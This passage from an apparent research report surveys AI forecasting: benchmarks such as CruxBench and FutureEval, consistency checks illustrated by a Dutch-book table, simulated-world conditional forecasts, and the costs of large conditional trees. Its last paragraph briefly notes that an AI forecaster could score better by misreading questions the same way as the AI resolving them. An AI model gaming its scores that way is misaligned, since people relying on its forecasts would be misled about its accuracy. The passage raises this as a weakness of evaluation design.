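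In *Paper-to-Forecast*, Hillebrandt (2026) built a similar system that starts from research papers and other expert material on subjects such as AI governance and biosecurity. Its 13 stages include an adversarial review, in which one agent looks for flaws in a question, another looks for loopholes, and a third rewrites the question or discards it. The system drafted more than 300 questions from six sources and narrowed them to 16.

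For the top two questions from each source, the system lists four events that could lead to the outcome and gives a formula for combining their probabilities. The formula models the possible routes, either as a chain, such as P(yes) = P(first event) × P(second event given the first), or as several paths, any of which is enough. The last forecasting stage merges the result with other estimates into one probability, but someone interested in routes would learn more from the probabilities of the separate events.

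Hillebrandt says a full run costs $15 to $30. That must be for the cheaper settings, because the most capable one costs about $20 per question, or $320 for all 16. The questions don't resolve until late 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the forecasts are accurate.

### Whether models choose good indicators

A question can be clear and resolvable but still not help a forecaster. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money. For each question, a model had to write an indicator that would resolve within a given 30-day period. The researchers measured how far the market price moved around the time the indicator resolved, using the same divergence that is used to calculate value of information.

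The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to moving a forecast from 50% to 57%. Picking a random moment would have scored 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to 55%, and picking the best moment in hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to 71%. Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing. More capable models did better, so newer ones may score higher.

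Small differences in wording could greatly change an indicator's score. One market was about whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's indicator was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. Traders had already reacted to them when charges followed four days later, and DeepSeek's indicator scored 0.002.

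Because the benchmark measures VOI for the endpoint, an indicator that revealed only who would build general AI would score zero.

Asking a model directly for the most important uncertainties may be the wrong method. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had small models predict which facts their own forecasts would disagree about, then generated many forecasts and compared them in pairs. The predictions matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle would. For one basketball game, a model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts disagreed about how well one team had forced opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game.

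Comparing forecasts in pairs suits pathway questions because it can show where forecasts with the same conclusion disagree. In one of the paper's examples, two forecasts support a bet on oil, but one predicts that demand will keep growing and the other that it will peak while supply shrinks faster. A question writer could have a model write a dozen accounts of how general AI arrives and turn their differences into questions.

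### AI forecasters against professionals

Metaculus compares AI forecasters, or bots, with its professional forecasters in its FutureEval tournament series. In the January to April 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the best bots and compared them with the professionals' combined forecasts. The bot team scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. However, nine of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot.

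By that summer, a bot had come third in the latest completed Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Its author, Scott Alexander, also paid $8 for an AI forecast of whether the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and gave a 7% chance. A rival company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

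These results mostly concern short-range, unconditional questions. Typical FutureEval questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Alexander also asked the two AI forecasters about a pathway, in which the US and China sign a treaty to slow AI with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave it probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander didn't accept these numbers, arguing that such an unusual event is outside the range where AI forecasters have proved themselves. The doubt is reasonable, but Alexander admits it is awkward for someone who wants other people to trust AI forecasters.

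### Testing whether the answers fit together

Long-range forecasts can't be scored for years, but anyone can check at once whether they are consistent. One rule is that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose a model gives a government takeover of an AI company a 50% chance, general AI a 60% chance if the takeover happens, and both together a 20% chance. The first two answers imply 30% for both. Someone who could bet at these odds would make money whatever happened, using three bets:

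- Buy a contract for $0.20 that pays $1 if both events happen.
- Sell a contract for $0.60 that pays $1 if general AI arrives after a takeover, with a refund if there is no takeover.
- Sell a contract for $0.30 that pays $0.60 if there is a takeover.

| What happens | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover and general AI | +$0.80 | −$0.40 | −$0.30 | +$0.10 |
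| Takeover only | −$0.20 | +$0.60 | −$0.30 | +$0.10 |
| No takeover | −$0.20 | $0 | +$0.30 | +$0.10 |

The certain profit of 10 cents equals the gap between 30% and 20%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used guaranteed profit of this kind to measure inconsistency. They counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed often:

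| Rule | Failures, questions from forecasting sites | Failures, questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite total 100% | 58% | 52% |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 41% | 66% |
| Law of total probability | 47% | 45% |

The conditional rule is harder to satisfy by accident. A model that always answers 50% passes the other three rules but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Violations of this rule were also among the best predictors of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on the questions from forecasting sites. But correcting a model's answers to satisfy one rule did not reliably make its forecasts more accurate.

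Newer models are much more consistent, at least on puzzles. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability, using problems such as judging a claim from the track records of its sources. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 percentage points, on average, of what their other answers implied. Several other models had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the question. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that training models on the outcomes of forecasts reduces their violations of Paleka and colleagues' rules.

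Models still have more trouble with questions about linked events, and a conditional tree is made up of such questions. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about stock returns and found that their answers were less consistent when questions connected two stocks or several days. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold.

A simple precaution is to ask for all the numbers in one conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on sets of related forecasting questions. When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the cases. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate was 10%. But a model that can see its earlier answers can choose the last number to fit, so its consistency may show only that it can do arithmetic. Forecasters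 A and B both pass every test but expect opposite routes, so even perfect consistency doesn't show which route is right.

### Conditional forecasts in simulated worlds

Simulations can test conditional forecasts more fully than real events can, because real events follow only one branch. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused a strategy game between five computer-run civilisations and ran it forward 1,000 times from that point. The share of runs in which an event happened gave its true probability, either overall or given a condition.

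In one study, 24 models made a forecast, were shown one fact about what happened next, and forecast again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. The average squared gap between forecast and truth was 0.119. A baseline that ignored the fact and used the average from other games scored 0.064, and no model beat it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had not seen the other games and mostly had little time to reason.

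The models did better in a simulated epidemic, where they forecast how many people would become infected if a vaccination campaign took place. All 23 models in that comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. This was a question about the effect of a policy, but the way vaccines work is well understood, unlike the effect of an AI treaty.

Astral Codex Ten suggests asking an AI forecaster to treat a conditional question as a causal one, because the AI has no money at stake in the exact wording. That would avoid the confusion in the 2023 workshop's policy questions, but nobody could score the answer.

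### The price of a thousand combinations

A tree with ten indicators has 2,047 numbers, which would take a person 34 hours at a minute each. Potash paid about $4 for 1,590 answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, so 2,047 similar answers would cost about $5. If each number needed a researched forecast at Alexander's price of $8, the tree would cost about $16,000, and even a tree with four indicators, which has 31 numbers, would cost about $250.

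Forecasts that are easy to generate may still be poor, because most combinations in a large tree are very unlikely. In a simulated city, Lee and colleagues asked models about rare events with an average probability of 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The ten-indicator tree has 1,024 combinations. If a model gave each one a probability of 1%, the total would be 1,024%. Scaling the forecasts down to total 100% would make the tree consistent, but every combination would be equally likely, so the tree wouldn't show which pathways are more likely than others.

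AI answers also can't replace a survey of experts when the aim is to learn what experts think. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compared the two on the same risk model, a network of events with conditional probabilities. The AI's estimates of harm differed from the experts', apparently because it treated a high score on a set of hacking exercises as weaker evidence that a model would be useful in practice. Such disagreements are worth finding, but that still requires interviewing experts. It would be sensible to ask experts only how likely each indicator is on each route, and have a model check their answers and calculate the rest.

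Using more models does not necessarily remove their mistakes. If three resolvers each get 10% of questions wrong, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they all make the same errors. Bosse and colleagues' three main resolvers ran on the same model, and on their own they would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. The models in CruxBench came from several companies, but their indicators for the same question were often similar. An AI forecaster could also earn a better score by misreading a question in the same way as the AI that resolves it. Having a person check 100 questions at 13 minutes each would take about 22 hours and catch some of these errors, but only after the questions had resolved.
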